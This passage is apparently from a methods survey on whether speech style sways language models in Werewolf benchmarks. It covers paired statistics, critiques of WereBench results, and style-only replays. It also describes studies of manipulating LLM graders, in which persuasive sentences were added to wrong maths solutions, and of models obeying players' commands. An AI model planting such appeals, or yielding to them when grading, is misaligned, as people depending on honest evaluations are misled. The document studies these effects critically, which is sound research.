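Changed answers do not always mean a change in accuracy, because random changes in both directions cancel out. A rewriter that alters every text in the same way is a greater danger when comparing accuracy. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), a study of reward models, which score other models' answers, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever it had been asked to change. Its remedy was to rewrite twice. In Werewolf, the evaluator would have a model neutralise a speech and then put the pressure back, and would compare the two rewrites, both of which would have clean spelling. The method assumes that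 the rewriter makes the same incidental changes in both directions, which is doubtful here because a model told to add pressure may also invent new reasons.

### Checking that the content survived

If a rewrite drops a reason or changes "certainly" to "perhaps", it changes the evidence, so the comparison no longer isolates wording. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually thorough check. In its version of Werewolf, a model first records its message in a fixed format, for example that player 7 recommends that player 2 vote for player 1. The model then puts the message into ordinary language, and the other players see only that version.

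A program compares each rewrite with the record and the original speech. It rejects any rewrite that omits a player's number or a role, changes agreement to disagreement, or adds a new "maybe". A second model then lists the reasons given in the original and checks that the rewrite includes each one.

Li and colleagues also tested a stricter version of the check, in which a model had to reconstruct the record from the rewrite alone. They prepared 315 rewrites, some faithful and some with one deliberate fault, such as a changed target or degree of certainty. The check caught 99.6% of the faulty ones and accepted 97.8% of the faithful ones.

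Subtler losses of meaning are harder to judge. Two of the researchers read 52 items, most of them rewritten to be either more polite or less polite, and decided whether each kept its meaning. They agreed on 37, which is only slightly better than chance given how often each said yes. Of the 13 indirect rewrites, there was only one that both accepted. One of the 13 replaced an open accusation with "I'll leave it to everyone else to decide what that pattern usually means."

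Transcripts of human games don't record what each speaker meant to convey. An evaluator could instead ask readers of each version the same factual questions: who claimed which role, who accused whom, for what reasons and how firmly. The answers should match, and someone who has seen only the rewritten version should confirm that the item's correct answer still follows.

Some rewrites will fail these checks, and dropping those rewrites may leave mostly the simpler speeches. Li and colleagues instead kept the original wording after two failed attempts, which reduces the measured effect. If a tenth of the items keep their original wording, a true gain of 4 points will be measured as about 3.6.

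### Fixes, breaks and the standard error

Suppose a model answers 1,000 items in both wordings. The rewrite fixes 60 items that the model got wrong in the original and breaks 40 that it got right. With *f* fixes, *b* breaks and *n* items:

gain = (*f* − *b*) / *n* = 20/1,000 = 2 points

standard error = √(*f* + *b* − (*f* − *b*)²/*n*) / *n* = √99.6 / 1,000 ≈ 1 point

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the gain probably lies between 0 and 4 points.

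If the evaluator instead spreads the 2,000 answers over 2,000 different items, half in each wording, and accuracy is about 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000), or about 2.2 points. The interval then runs from −2.4 to 6.4. The interval is wider because one group may happen to contain harder items. Without pairing, the evaluator would need 10,000 answers to get a standard error of 1 point.

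Pairing sometimes saves less. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared language models on shared questions and found that pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15. The saving is greater when the two sets of answers mostly agree, as they should when one model answers two wordings of the same item.

McNemar's test checks whether fixes and breaks could be equally likely. As *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains, it uses only the items on which the two versions disagree, here 100 of the 1,000. A common form of the test, which appears in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), is:

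χ² = (|*f* − *b*| − 1)² / (*f* + *b*) = 19²/100 = 3.61

The result falls just short of 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. Without the −1, which corrects for the counts being whole numbers, it would be 4.00, just above the threshold. A gain this close to the threshold is weak evidence with or without the correction.

A rewrite that fixed 20 items and broke none would also gain 2 points, but its standard error would be only 0.4. The 40 items that this rewrite broke are worth examining separately, because it may have removed something useful from them, such as a slip in a wolf's speech that revealed its role.

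Some answers change from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, between paired versions only because models do not always give the same answer to the same prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that this variation usually adds more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions does. Averaging several answers to each version reduces it. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), going from one answer to ten on each of 198 questions lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

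### Why whole games are the independent units

These calculations assume that items are independent, but items from the same game are related. If a wolf's lie on the first day misleads a model, the model may get ten later questions about that game wrong. A rewrite that makes the lie unpersuasive may then correct all ten answers, and counting them as ten independent successes exaggerates the evidence.

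Kotawala corrects for this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the number of items per game. ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike the gains within a game are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than gains from different games and 1 if they are identical. If the 1,000 items come from 50 games of 20 items each and the ICC is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 2.9, which raises it from 1 point to 1.7. The interval then runs from −1.3 to 5.3, which includes zero.

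The correction can be even larger. Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Adding new games helps more than writing more questions about the same ones. With 50 games and an ICC of 0.1, even an unlimited number of questions would provide no more information than 500 independent ones.

McNemar's test does not account for grouping, so it can make results from a few games look too certain. Li and colleagues instead resampled whole games. They drew 30 games at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result. They did this 2,000 times to see how much the result varied. If a change in wording has no effect, each game's difference is as likely to be positive as negative. To test for significance, they therefore flipped the signs of the games' differences at random and counted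 how often the average was as large as the real one.

### Correcting for many comparisons

An evaluator who tries two variants on six models with two kinds of question makes 24 comparisons. Even if neither variant has an effect, about one comparison in twenty will pass the 5% threshold. If the 24 comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 71%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which here lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.002. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real effects. It applies the full correction to the smallest p-value, a slightly weaker one to the next, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, the smallest p-value among 15 tests was 0.009, which is below 0.05 on its own but rises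 to about 0.13 after correction.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method may be better for an exploratory search across many models. It allows a few false findings but limits their expected share among the findings the evaluator reports. With any of these methods, the evaluator should decide which comparisons count before seeing the results. Otherwise, the evaluator can easily leave out failed comparisons and correct for too few.

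### No detected effect and a small effect

A test can miss a real effect because it has too few items. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) puts the smallest effect that a test will detect 80% of the time at 2.8 standard errors. That is 2.8 points for the 1,000 paired items, treated as independent, and 6.3 points for the 2,000 unpaired answers. The unpaired test would detect a true gain of 2 points only about 15% of the time, so failing to find a gain would be very weak evidence that there was none.

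To show that an effect is small, the evaluator must first define "small". *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) recommends declaring a margin in advance and running two one-sided tests, one against each end of it, which amounts to checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin. For example, if the margin is 3 points either way and the measured gain is 0.5 points, a standard error of 1 point gives an interval from −1.1 to 2.1, so the effect counts as small. A standard error of 2.2 points gives an interval from −3.1 to 4.1, which extends beyond the margin, so the result doesn't settle whether the effect is small.

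Li and colleagues found no significant effect of wording on players' trust in a speaker. Their estimates were accurate to within 0.03 points on a ten-point scale, which rules out any effect of practical importance. One of their comparisons of votes was inconclusive. Its interval ran from 1.3 to 7.3 percentage points, but it failed Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, so it neither establishes an effect nor shows that wording leaves votes unchanged.

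Concluding from the two-by-two table that only the reminder helps requires evidence that the rewrite's effect is small, and a failure to detect an effect is not enough. Suppose the reminder gains 2.2 points and the rewrite 1.6, each with a standard error of 1 point. Before any correction for multiple comparisons, the reminder's gain is significant at the 5% level and the rewrite's is not. But the gains differ by only 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 if the two estimates are independent, so the experiment is not good evidence that the reminder helped more.

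## Rule reminders and neutral summaries in televised Werewolf games

Song and colleagues tested the reminder and the rewrite on WereBench, their dataset of more than 100 hours of televised Werewolf. It covers over 80 games and 15 versions of the rules. They score models on it with a method they call WereAlign.

The games have twelve players and a host. The players elect a sheriff, whose vote counts as one and a half votes. Some versions add unusual roles, such as the White Wolf King, a wolf who can end the day by revealing himself and eliminating another player along with himself, or an Elder who can silence a speaker. WereBench is useful for testing rule reminders because it has many unusual roles that models can get wrong.

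*Game Arena* (2026), by contrast, describes a set of competitive games for comparing language models in which every Werewolf game uses the same classic eight-player version, so that the difficulty comes from the players' strategies and not from extra rules. A rule reminder would therefore have much less to correct.

### Nine answers to choose from

Song and colleagues used language models to turn the recordings and transcripts into a log of each game and to write questions from it. Each question puts the model in one player's seat at a particular moment and offers nine answers, one of them correct. There are five kinds of question:

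| Kind of question | What the model has to work out | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Role inference | A player's role | The player's real role |
| Strategic judgment | The best decision for a player | What happened next in the game |
| Deception reasoning | What is false or inconsistent in a speech | A logical error or a conflict with the facts |
| Persuasive statements | The motive behind a remark | The motive that best fits the speaker's position |
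| Counterfactual trade-off | The direct consequence of an action | A consequence that really followed |

A model that guessed would get 11% right. Song and colleagues tested 15 models and call a model's average over the five kinds its speech score. The scores ranged from 31.7% for GPT-5-nano to 72.0% for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

Models also wrote the wrong answers. For some, they changed the facts of the game, for example by hiding a decisive speech, and found the best move under the changed facts. For others, they reasoned with a common bias, such as trusting a player for being friendly. A wrong answer based on friendliness comes close to a direct test of being swayed, because a model that picks it may have been swayed by the speaker's manner. But the published scores count only correct answers, so they do not show how often models chose such answers.

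### Voting like the winners' best player

Two further tasks concern decisions. In one, the model votes and gets credit if its vote matches that of the winning side's most valuable player (MVP) in the same round. In the other, the model names the players it thinks belong to the opposing side, and Song and colleagues compare its list with the true roles. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored highest on votes (78.2%), and GPT-5 scored highest on roles (61.6%).

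The MVP's vote is a questionable standard. If two wolves are still in the game and the MVP votes for one of them, a model that votes for the other gets no credit. The MVP may also have known something the model did not. A Seer who learned during the night that player 4 is a wolf has an excellent reason to vote for them, but the model sees only public information, which may point to someone else.

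When the wolves win, the MVP is a wolf, so matching the MVP's vote usually means voting out a villager. Some of the nine-answer questions also put the model on the wolf side, such as one about how the last surviving wolf can still turn the game around. Answering it tests how well the model can plan a deception, but gives little evidence of whether other players can deceive it.

Following the crowd may raise a model's vote score. A winning side has usually gathered enough votes against its targets, and its MVP probably cast one of them. A model that voted for whoever most players had named would therefore often match the MVP's vote. By the definitions used here, such a model could be yielding to a majority and still score well.

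These flaws are the same in every version of a question, so they cannot by themselves create a difference between versions, but they do affect how to interpret one. A rise in a model's vote score means it has become more like the winners' best player, either because it deduces better or because it follows the crowd more closely.

### What the reminder and the summary change

The rule reminder is one or two sentences copied word for word from the rulebook of the version in play. Song and colleagues chose sentences relevant to the question, such as those on when a player may use an ability or what counts as a win.

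Each model's context already includes the rules, so the reminder only repeats one of them. If a model does better with the reminder, it was probably overlooking the rule or failing to apply it.

The reminder also gives the model a hint, sometimes a strong one, about which rule matters. One question asks for the most doubtful step in an argument by player 12, who says that a departing wolf falsely named players 5 and 12 as lovers, and that the other wolves believed this and killed player 5. In that game, lovers die together. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models tested, answered that player 12's survival contradicts this rule. That survival does prove that the two were not lovers, but player 12 had already said that the claim was false. A reminder of the lovers rule would steer a model towards this answer, whether or not it is the best one.

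For objective speech rewriting, a model wrote summaries that, according to Song and colleagues, keep the claims, who made them, the votes and each night's announced results, but remove commands and anything phrased like an instruction. People then checked the summaries for fidelity and neutrality.

Each model answered only one version of each question, chosen at random. Song and colleagues did this to avoid memory effects, but a language model does not remember an earlier prompt unless the evaluator includes it in the next one. The precaution therefore has little benefit, and comparing each model's answers to both versions of the same question would have been more precise. The experiment also had no version with both changes, so it could not detect a model that improves only with both.

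### The results for six models

Song and colleagues tested the two changes on six models, all from 2025. They report relative changes, which can look large. For example, Gemini-2.5-Flash's score for decisions rose from 49.6% to 52.9% with summaries, a gain of 3.3 percentage points that they report as 6.7%. The table gives each model's original score and the change in points.

| Model | Speech score | With reminder | With summaries | Decision score | With reminder | With summaries |
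|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 31.7 | +1.8 | +0.1 | 43.0 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.8 | +1.1 | +0.2 | 56.4 | −0.5 | +0.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 57.6 | +1.2 | −2.7 | 49.6 | −0.1 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 60.2 | +0.1 | +0.6 | 68.1 | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 60.3 | +0.6 | −1.1 | 61.7 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.4 | −0.2 | −3.4 | 53.8 | −1.4 | +2.9 |

The decision score is the average of the vote score and the role score. The original decision scores in the table use the vote and role scores that Song and colleagues report for each model in their main results.

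Song and colleagues conclude that the rule reminder helps weaker models, which have trouble keeping track of the context, while stronger models such as GPT-5 gain little. They also conclude that summaries generally improve decisions because they remove statements that a model might mistake for commands. If they are right, the weaker models' errors are partly reasoning failures, and some bad votes by Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1 come from obeying other players.

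### Four percentages that do not match the scores

Song and colleagues report twelve relative changes for decisions, and four of them do not match the paper's own scores. The other eight match to within rounding, as do all twelve for speech.

| Result | Original score | New score | Printed change | Recalculated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano with summaries | 43.0 | 43.2 | −4.1% | +0.5% |
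| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with reminder | 68.1 | 67.7 | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with reminder | 53.8 | 52.4 | −0.8% | −2.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with summaries | 53.8 | 56.7 | +6.9% | +5.4% |

For DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the most likely explanation is a plus sign where there should be a minus. The two DeepSeek-R1 figures would be roughly right if the model's original score had been about 53%, so Song and colleagues may have calculated them from a different run.

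The error in the GPT-5-nano figures matters most because it affects whether summaries raised the decision scores of all six models or only five. If the printed score of 43.2 is right, all six rose. If the percentage is right, the new score should be 41.2, which differs by one digit, and GPT-5-nano lost 1.8 points. If summaries had no effect and the models' results were independent, all six scores would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time, but at least five would do so 22% of the time. The results are not independent, since the models answered questions about the same games, so even six gains would be weaker evidence than the 3% suggests.

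Other figures contain errors too. Song and colleagues report the standard deviation of each score over five runs of the same test. They give 9 points for Gemini-2.5-Flash's speech score, but that score is an average over five kinds of question, none of which varied by more than 6 points, and an average cannot vary more than its most variable part. They give 60 points for GPT-5's vote score, presumably instead of 6. They also count 32.4 million tokens (words or parts of words) of speech over 100 hours, which would be 90 tokens a second, far faster than anyone talks.

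A later version of *Beyond Survival* might have corrected these numbers. In June 2026, the ACL Anthology, an online library of research on language technology, listed six papers under the lead author's name, Zirui Song. The newest was from 2025, and *Beyond Survival* was not among the six. A revised version could still exist outside the Anthology.

### A test with about 33 votes

Song and colleagues report no significance test for the two changes, so it is worth estimating how much the scores could differ by chance.

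The vote scores indicate that the test included 33 votes. To three decimal places, the scores of all 15 models in the main results are multiples of 1/165. For example, GPT-5-nano's 0.364 is 60/165, and GPT-5's 0.618 is 102/165. Only about one in six three-decimal numbers has this property, so the pattern is almost certainly not a coincidence. Each model answered every item five times, so 165 answers correspond to 33 votes.

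A model that changes one of the 33 votes in all five runs moves its vote score by 3 points and its decision score by 1.5. If the role scores stayed the same, the two largest effects of summaries on decisions, Gemini-2.5-Flash's gain of 3.3 points and DeepSeek-R1's gain of 2.9, would each amount to about two votes, and GPT-5's gain of 0.8 points would be half a vote. If Song and colleagues divided the votes evenly among the three versions, each version had only 11, and one changed vote would move the decision score by 4.5 points, more than any change in the table.

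The speech score is based on more questions. The prompt for writing them asks for 30 per game, so 80 games would give 2,400. If each version received a third of them, the difference between two versions would have a standard error of up to 2.5 points, without allowing for related questions from the same game. All the changes in the speech scores are less than 1.5 times that standard error.

Song and colleagues' results look stronger when compared with the spread over repeated runs. The standard deviation of the speech score across runs was about 1 point for GPT-5-nano and about 2 for DeepSeek-R1. Averaging five runs cuts this error by more than half, so random variation in the models' answers probably does not explain all of GPT-5-nano's 1.8-point gain or DeepSeek-R1's 3.4-point loss. But rerunning the same questions cannot show how much the scores depend on which questions went to which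 version.

### Whether weaker models need the rules

The pattern of gains supports the claim about reminders. The three models with the lowest original speech scores gained between 1.1 and 1.8 points, while the other three ranged from a loss of 0.2 to a gain of 0.6. Chance could produce this pattern, but so would a real difference in how well models apply the rules.

Even if the gains are real, they are small compared with the number of errors. GPT-5-nano got 68.3% of the speech questions wrong without the reminder and 66.5% wrong with it. The net gain is less than 3% of its original errors, and the same is true of GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Either misread rules cause few of the errors on these questions, or one or two sentences from the rulebook are not enough to correct them.

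The decision scores fit the claim less well. If weaker models voted badly because they misapplied the rules, a reminder should have improved their decisions. Instead, the scores of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini fell slightly, as did those of three of the other four models. These drops could also be due to chance. Or a single rule may seldom decide a vote, though it can decide a question about one contradiction in a speech.

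Song and colleagues attribute the gains to the weaker models' limited ability to track the context. Comparing their two changes helps test this explanation, because summaries make the context much shorter. Speeches in these games average 390 tokens, so one round of speeches by twelve players takes about 4,700. If GPT-5-nano often lost track of what had happened, a shorter record should have helped it, yet summaries raised its speech score by only 0.1 points and its decision score by at most 0.2. The summaries may have cancelled the benefit by leaving out details it needed. Alternatively, the reminder may have helped by pointing to the relevant rule, and the length of the context may have mattered little.

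The experiment had no control condition with an irrelevant rule of the same length, so the added text itself may also have affected the results.

### Whether the summaries removed commands

Song and colleagues say that the summaries remove commands, but the summary prompt they print does not mention commands. It specifies a rewrite "word for word into a concise, evidence-based summary", with a neutral tone, no added information and everything on a single line. The quoted instruction is contradictory, because a word-for-word rewrite is not concise.

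A model following the prompt could remove the command from "Vote 4 now!" by turning it into "Player 2 called for a vote against player 4". It could also write "Player 2: vote for player 4", which is concise and fairly neutral but still a command. The people who checked the summaries may have corrected such cases, but careful checkers can disagree about whether a rewrite is faithful, as the politeness rewrites of Li and colleagues showed.

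Even if the checkers removed every command, the summaries would still differ from the speeches in other ways that could improve a vote. They are shorter and probably leave out repetition, digressions and some of the players' jargon, such as "gold water" for someone declared to be good. They also bring the accusations closer together, which makes it easier for a model to tell whom most players suspect. Because the MVP often votes with the winning majority, knowing the majority's suspect could by itself raise the vote score.

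The two decision tasks could help separate these explanations. A player who says "vote for 4" is telling others how to vote, so removing commands should improve votes more than judgments about roles. A shorter and clearer record should help with both. But Song and colleagues report only the average of the two scores for the rewritten games, so readers can't tell whether votes improved more. The two scores could differ widely in the original games, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.2% on votes and 43.4% on roles.

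An evaluator could also look for obedience more directly by counting how many of a model's wrong votes in the original version went to a player whom someone had just told the others to vote out. Comparing summaries with and without commands would then show whether the commands caused those errors.

Li and colleagues found no clear effect of phrasing on votes, so phrasing alone is somewhat less likely to explain the gains from summaries. But they tested a different model, and the people in WereBench may give blunter orders than language models do.

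### Better votes and worse answers about rhetoric

With summaries, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 3 points higher on decisions and about 3 points lower on the speech questions. GPT-5's scores changed in the same directions by about 1 point each. If these changes are more than chance, they may have occurred because the two tests require different information.

Voting well mostly requires knowing who claimed which role, who accused whom and how each player voted, and a good summary contains all of this. Many of the speech questions, however, are about the speech itself. In one, a wolf tells player 12 that only a wolf would try to stir people up as player 12 has done, and the model has to identify the purpose of the remark. Qwen3-32B answered that the wolf wanted to make player 12's attempt to rally votes look like typical wolf behaviour. The question quotes the remark, so a summary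 would not hide it. But judging whether player 12 had been calmly making a case or whipping up anger requires his own words, and a neutral summary might include only that he had asked others to vote with him.

Another question requires the model to work out what a player is trying to hide when they make an emotional show of changing sides after a false accusation. A neutral summary removes the performance that the model is supposed to see through.

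If this explanation is right, the losses should be largest on questions about persuasive statements and deception, while role inference should stay the same or improve. The published table for the two changes gives only the average across all five kinds of question. A lower average could therefore mean that the model became worse at reading rhetoric because the summaries contained less of it, even if its deduction did not get worse.

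Summaries also preserve some of the statements that can sway a model. One role-inference question asks the model to judge player 3, who has stated flatly that player 7 is not the Witch. One possible answer is that player 3 is probably a wolf who knows whom the wolves attacked. The model K2-Think instead chose the answer that player 3 was probably good, because he had called himself a villager and said he had been too cautious to vote. A wolf could easily say both, and a faithful summary would include both. It would also include every accusation, and accusations shifted models' suspicions in the Werewolf experiment by Yang and colleagues.

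## Changing only how a player speaks

The summaries of the televised speeches changed several things at once, any of which could have improved the votes. In Li and colleagues' version of Werewolf, only one player's wording changes. That player makes the same claims and gives the same reasons, and the other players continue the game from there.

### One speech in four versions

In the LURK Werewolf framework, DeepSeek Flash plays all seven players, two of whom are wolves. Before each speech, the model records its intended message as one of 14 kinds of speech act, such as claiming a role, questioning someone or recommending a vote. In some replays, a rewriter then replaces the sentence that expresses that act before the other players read it.

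In the first experiment, the rewriter changes a player's register, meaning the range of vocabulary and sentence structure. In one speech, a player advises player 2, the sheriff, to have player 1 executed. The table shows two fragments of the reason the player gives.

| Version | What player 1 did | What this did to player 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "P1's only substantive move was suppressing the Seer's information" | "deflecting attention onto P4" |
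| Simple | "P1's only real move was to shut down the Seer's info" | "push the blame onto P4" |
| Neutral paraphrase | (the same words as the original) | "turning attention toward P4" |
| Rich | "his sole substantive contribution was to stifle the Seer's information" | "divert suspicion onto P4" |

All three rewrites passed the automatic checks, but their meanings differ slightly. Pushing the blame onto someone is worse than deflecting attention. The rich version also turns "you should aim today's execution at P1" into "I'd direct today's execution toward P1", a milder recommendation. The neutral paraphrase leaves the first fragment unchanged, although the rewriter was told to reword every clause.

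The second experiment varies how politely a player speaks, drawing on a theory in which a speaker can state a point directly, appeal to solidarity, show deference or hint. In one example, a player tells player 1, "you should vote to execute P2 today". The direct version drops "you should", and the friendly version adds "let's stick together on this one". Both versions keep the player's reason for the vote word for word.

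### Replaying a day beside its control

The experiments run as follows.

1. The models play 30 games once, and the program saves the state of each game at the start of every day.
2. The program picks one living player as the speaker and replays the day, rewriting that player's speeches. The replay covers the discussion, the vote, the night's actions and the next round of ratings, in which players score each other's reliability from 1 to 10.
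3. The program also runs two control replays of the same day, with nothing rewritten.
4. Li and colleagues compare every replay with the original day. They count how many of the other players' votes and night targets changed, and measure how far the ratings moved.
5. The program repeats all this with each living player as the speaker.

The 30 games yield 289 combinations of a speaker and a day. The register experiment needs five replays for each combination (two controls and three rewrites), or 1,445. The politeness experiment needs ten (two controls and four settings run twice each), or 2,890. Together, the two experiments need 4,335 replays.

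To reduce noise, all replays of a given speaker and day reuse the saved responses up to the speaker's first rewritten speech. After that, the players generate new responses.

The controls matter because DeepSeek Flash can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. With no rewriting, 14.2% of votes changed in the register experiment and 16.0% in the politeness experiment. Without a control replay, an evaluator might attribute this variation to the new wording.

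The two experiments used the same games, speakers and days, and neither set of controls altered any text. The 1.8-point gap between them is therefore probably chance, and it roughly indicates how large an effect must be to deserve attention.

### Small changes in votes and almost none in trust

In the register experiment, the simple and rich versions changed slightly more votes than the control, and the neutral paraphrase changed slightly fewer.

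| Speaker's register | Votes that changed | Difference from control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (control) | 14.2% | – | – |
| Neutral paraphrase | 12.1% | −2.1 points | −4.5 to 0.2 |
| Simple | 16.3% | +2.1 points | −0.7 to 4.8 |
| Rich | 16.0% | +1.8 points | −0.8 to 4.6 |

Li and colleagues highlight a difference of about 4 points between the neutral paraphrase and either of the other two versions. With five other voters, that is about one extra changed vote every five days. The difference is not statistically significant after correction for the 15 comparisons they made, and there are two further reasons to doubt it.

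First, about half of it comes from the low figure for the paraphrase. There is no obvious reason why rewording a speech would make the other players repeat their original votes more often than leaving it unchanged would, so the low figure was probably due to chance. If we assume that paraphrasing has no effect and pool it with the two controls, 13.5% of votes change without any shift in register, and the simple and rich versions add 2.8 and 2.5 percentage points.

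Second, the versions differ in how much text they alter. In a pilot of the register rewrites, the neutral paraphrase changed 10% of the text, the simple version 25% and the rich version 46%. In Yang, Levy and colleagues' experiment on medical questions, heavier paraphrasing changed more answers even though it was meant to preserve the substance. The players may therefore have reacted to the amount of rewording. Ruling this out would require a heavier neutral paraphrase.

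Changing the speaker's politeness had even less effect. Li and colleagues made the speaker direct to everyone, friendly to everyone, friendly only to trusted players, or friendly only to distrusted ones. The differences from the control ranged from −1.4 to +1.0 points, and every interval included zero. The direct setting changed more votes by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.9 to 2.8, which is not clear evidence that models obey blunt orders more readily than recommendations.

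Ratings moved by 0.62 points on average in the controls, and no rewrite added more than about 0.01 to that. All the intervals lie within 0.03 points of zero. However, this measure counts movement in either direction, so larger random changes could hide a slight but consistent loss of trust. Speaking in a friendly way to everyone lowered the village side's rating of the speaker by 0.08 points before correction, while the undirected measure stayed the same. On a ten-point scale, that drop is too small to change many decisions.

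The results for votes are less conclusive. The intervals in the table imply a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the experiment would reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more. The experiment also counts changed votes regardless of who received them. A wolf who won over one villager and put off another would therefore score the same as a wolf who won over both, though only the second would benefit.

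### Styles that the replays did not test

All the players were copies of one model. DeepSeek Flash may be unusually indifferent to style, and other models may not be.

The range of styles was also narrow, since even the "simple" speakers sounded fluent. When a model graded passages on the European language proficiency scale, which runs from A for beginners to C for proficient speakers, it put 11 of 18 simple passages in band C and the other seven in band B. Human readers could tell simple passages from rich ones every time, but those passages came from the pilot, which used a different rewriting model. Nobody rated the register rewrites that the players read.

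The direct setting had little to change. Li and colleagues labelled 1,429 speeches from a separate set of 30 games and found that 88% were already direct (87% for wolves and 88% for villagers). In addition, 11% of the direct rewrites failed the checks, so the players saw the original sentence.

The two researchers' poor agreement on whether the politeness rewrites kept their meaning is less damaging than it looks. They agreed on 71% of items, against 66% expected by chance, so Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.14:

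κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

But hints made up two thirds of the items that either researcher faulted, so Li and colleagues left them out of the replays. Both researchers accepted 18 of the 23 direct or friendly rewrites. The remaining losses are also more likely to create a false effect than to hide a real one, because dropping a reason from a speech gives listeners good grounds to vote differently.

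The replays also excluded deferential speech, even though both researchers judged that it kept the meaning in 12 of 13 cases, the best result of the four strategies. Li and colleagues left it out because deference works mainly through hedges such as "perhaps", and they did not want to mix politeness with certainty. The instructions to the register rewriter also ruled out any change in aggression. The test therefore never included insistent, urgent or hesitant speech, which seems the most likely to sway a listener.

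Finally, each replay lasts only a day. A player who sounds authoritative for several days might build a reputation, and the experiment would miss it.

### Expert tone and appeals to a judge

Some experiments outside games have found that a speaker's style affects how much models defer to them. In *Sounding vs. Being an Expert*, Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2026) separated the effect of stating credentials from the effect of writing in a sophisticated register when a user asserts something false. They used questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, and tested open-weight models in English and several varieties of Spanish and Portuguese. Some models deferred more to a sophisticated tone than to stated expertise. The effect also varied significantly between regional varieties of the same language.

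*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) initially appears to support the same conclusion. The researchers asked 14 models to grade wrong solutions to maths problems on a scale of 0 to 5, with and without an added sentence meant to persuade the grader. They used seven kinds of appeal and problems from six sources. The largest increase they report for a single appeal is 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo raised its average grade for one set of competition problems from 3.88 to 4.19. Combining two appeals raised Qwen 2.5 14B's grades by up to 10.6%.

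They report detailed scores for four of the models, which gives 24 results for each appeal. They averaged the effect only over the cases where the grade rose, which makes every appeal look effective. The last column below averages all 24 reported changes for each appeal.

| Appeal | What the added sentence tells the judge | Grades that rose, of 24 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | You have approved this kind of reasoning before | 22 | +3.2% |
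| Reciprocity | I worked hard on this and trust you to reflect that | 23 | +2.2% |
| Identity | Your commitment to logic fits this solution | 20 | +1.8% |
| Authority | An expert has checked this solution | 18 | +1.5% |
| Flattery | Your expertise will let you see the reasoning | 16 | +0.4% |
| Majority | About 93% of people agree with this solution | 11 | −0.7% |
| Pity | This may have limitations, but conditions were hard | 7 | −1.0% |

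By the definitions used here, most of these appeals add content, although Hwang and colleagues describe them as persuasive language added to otherwise identical solutions. "An expert has checked this" is a claim that, if true, would be a reason to raise the grade. The appeal to pity includes an admission that the solution may be flawed, which could explain why it tended to lower grades. Flattery comes closest to changing only the wording, and it had almost no effect on average.

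A judge who can check the mathematics should still ignore all seven appeals, so the higher grades are real failures. But they are closer to overtrusting a source than to responding to style. The appeals also made the solutions longer, and the experiment had no control that added a neutral sentence of the same length.

The appeals did not always raise the models' grades. When told that most people agreed with the solution, GPT-4o lowered its grades on all six sets of problems, by between 2.6% and 6.5%. It may have treated the irrelevant claim as a warning sign, which would also be an overreaction, since the mathematics had not changed.

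Evidence on register alone is weaker. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) rewrote 50 true celebrity stories in the style of serious news and asked four models whether they were fake. The share that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called fake stayed at 10%, because the rewriting fixed three errors and caused three new ones. For GPT-5.2, it fixed two errors and caused seven, raising the share from 22% to 32%. A split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time by chance.

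Comparisons between casual and formal arguments can also mix style with content. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), two of the three formal rebuttals include some or all of the challenger's reasoning, while the casual ones are short remarks such as "Are you sure?" A model that responds differently to the two types might be reacting to the reasoning rather than the tone.

### What could reconcile the findings

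The simplest explanation is that much of the apparent effect of style comes from content. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the answer a user puts forward from the attitude surrounding it and found that, for short factual questions, the answer accounted for almost all of the effect. In the Werewolf replays, the accusation is the same in every version, so any influence it has is also present in the control.

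*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) compared 21 ways of stating an opinion, using 14 models and about 42,000 factual questions. Telling a model not to let the user down, or that the user would evaluate its response, changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points compared with the alternatives in the same group. The user's confidence and who the user cited mattered much more, and both are part of the information the listener gets from a message.

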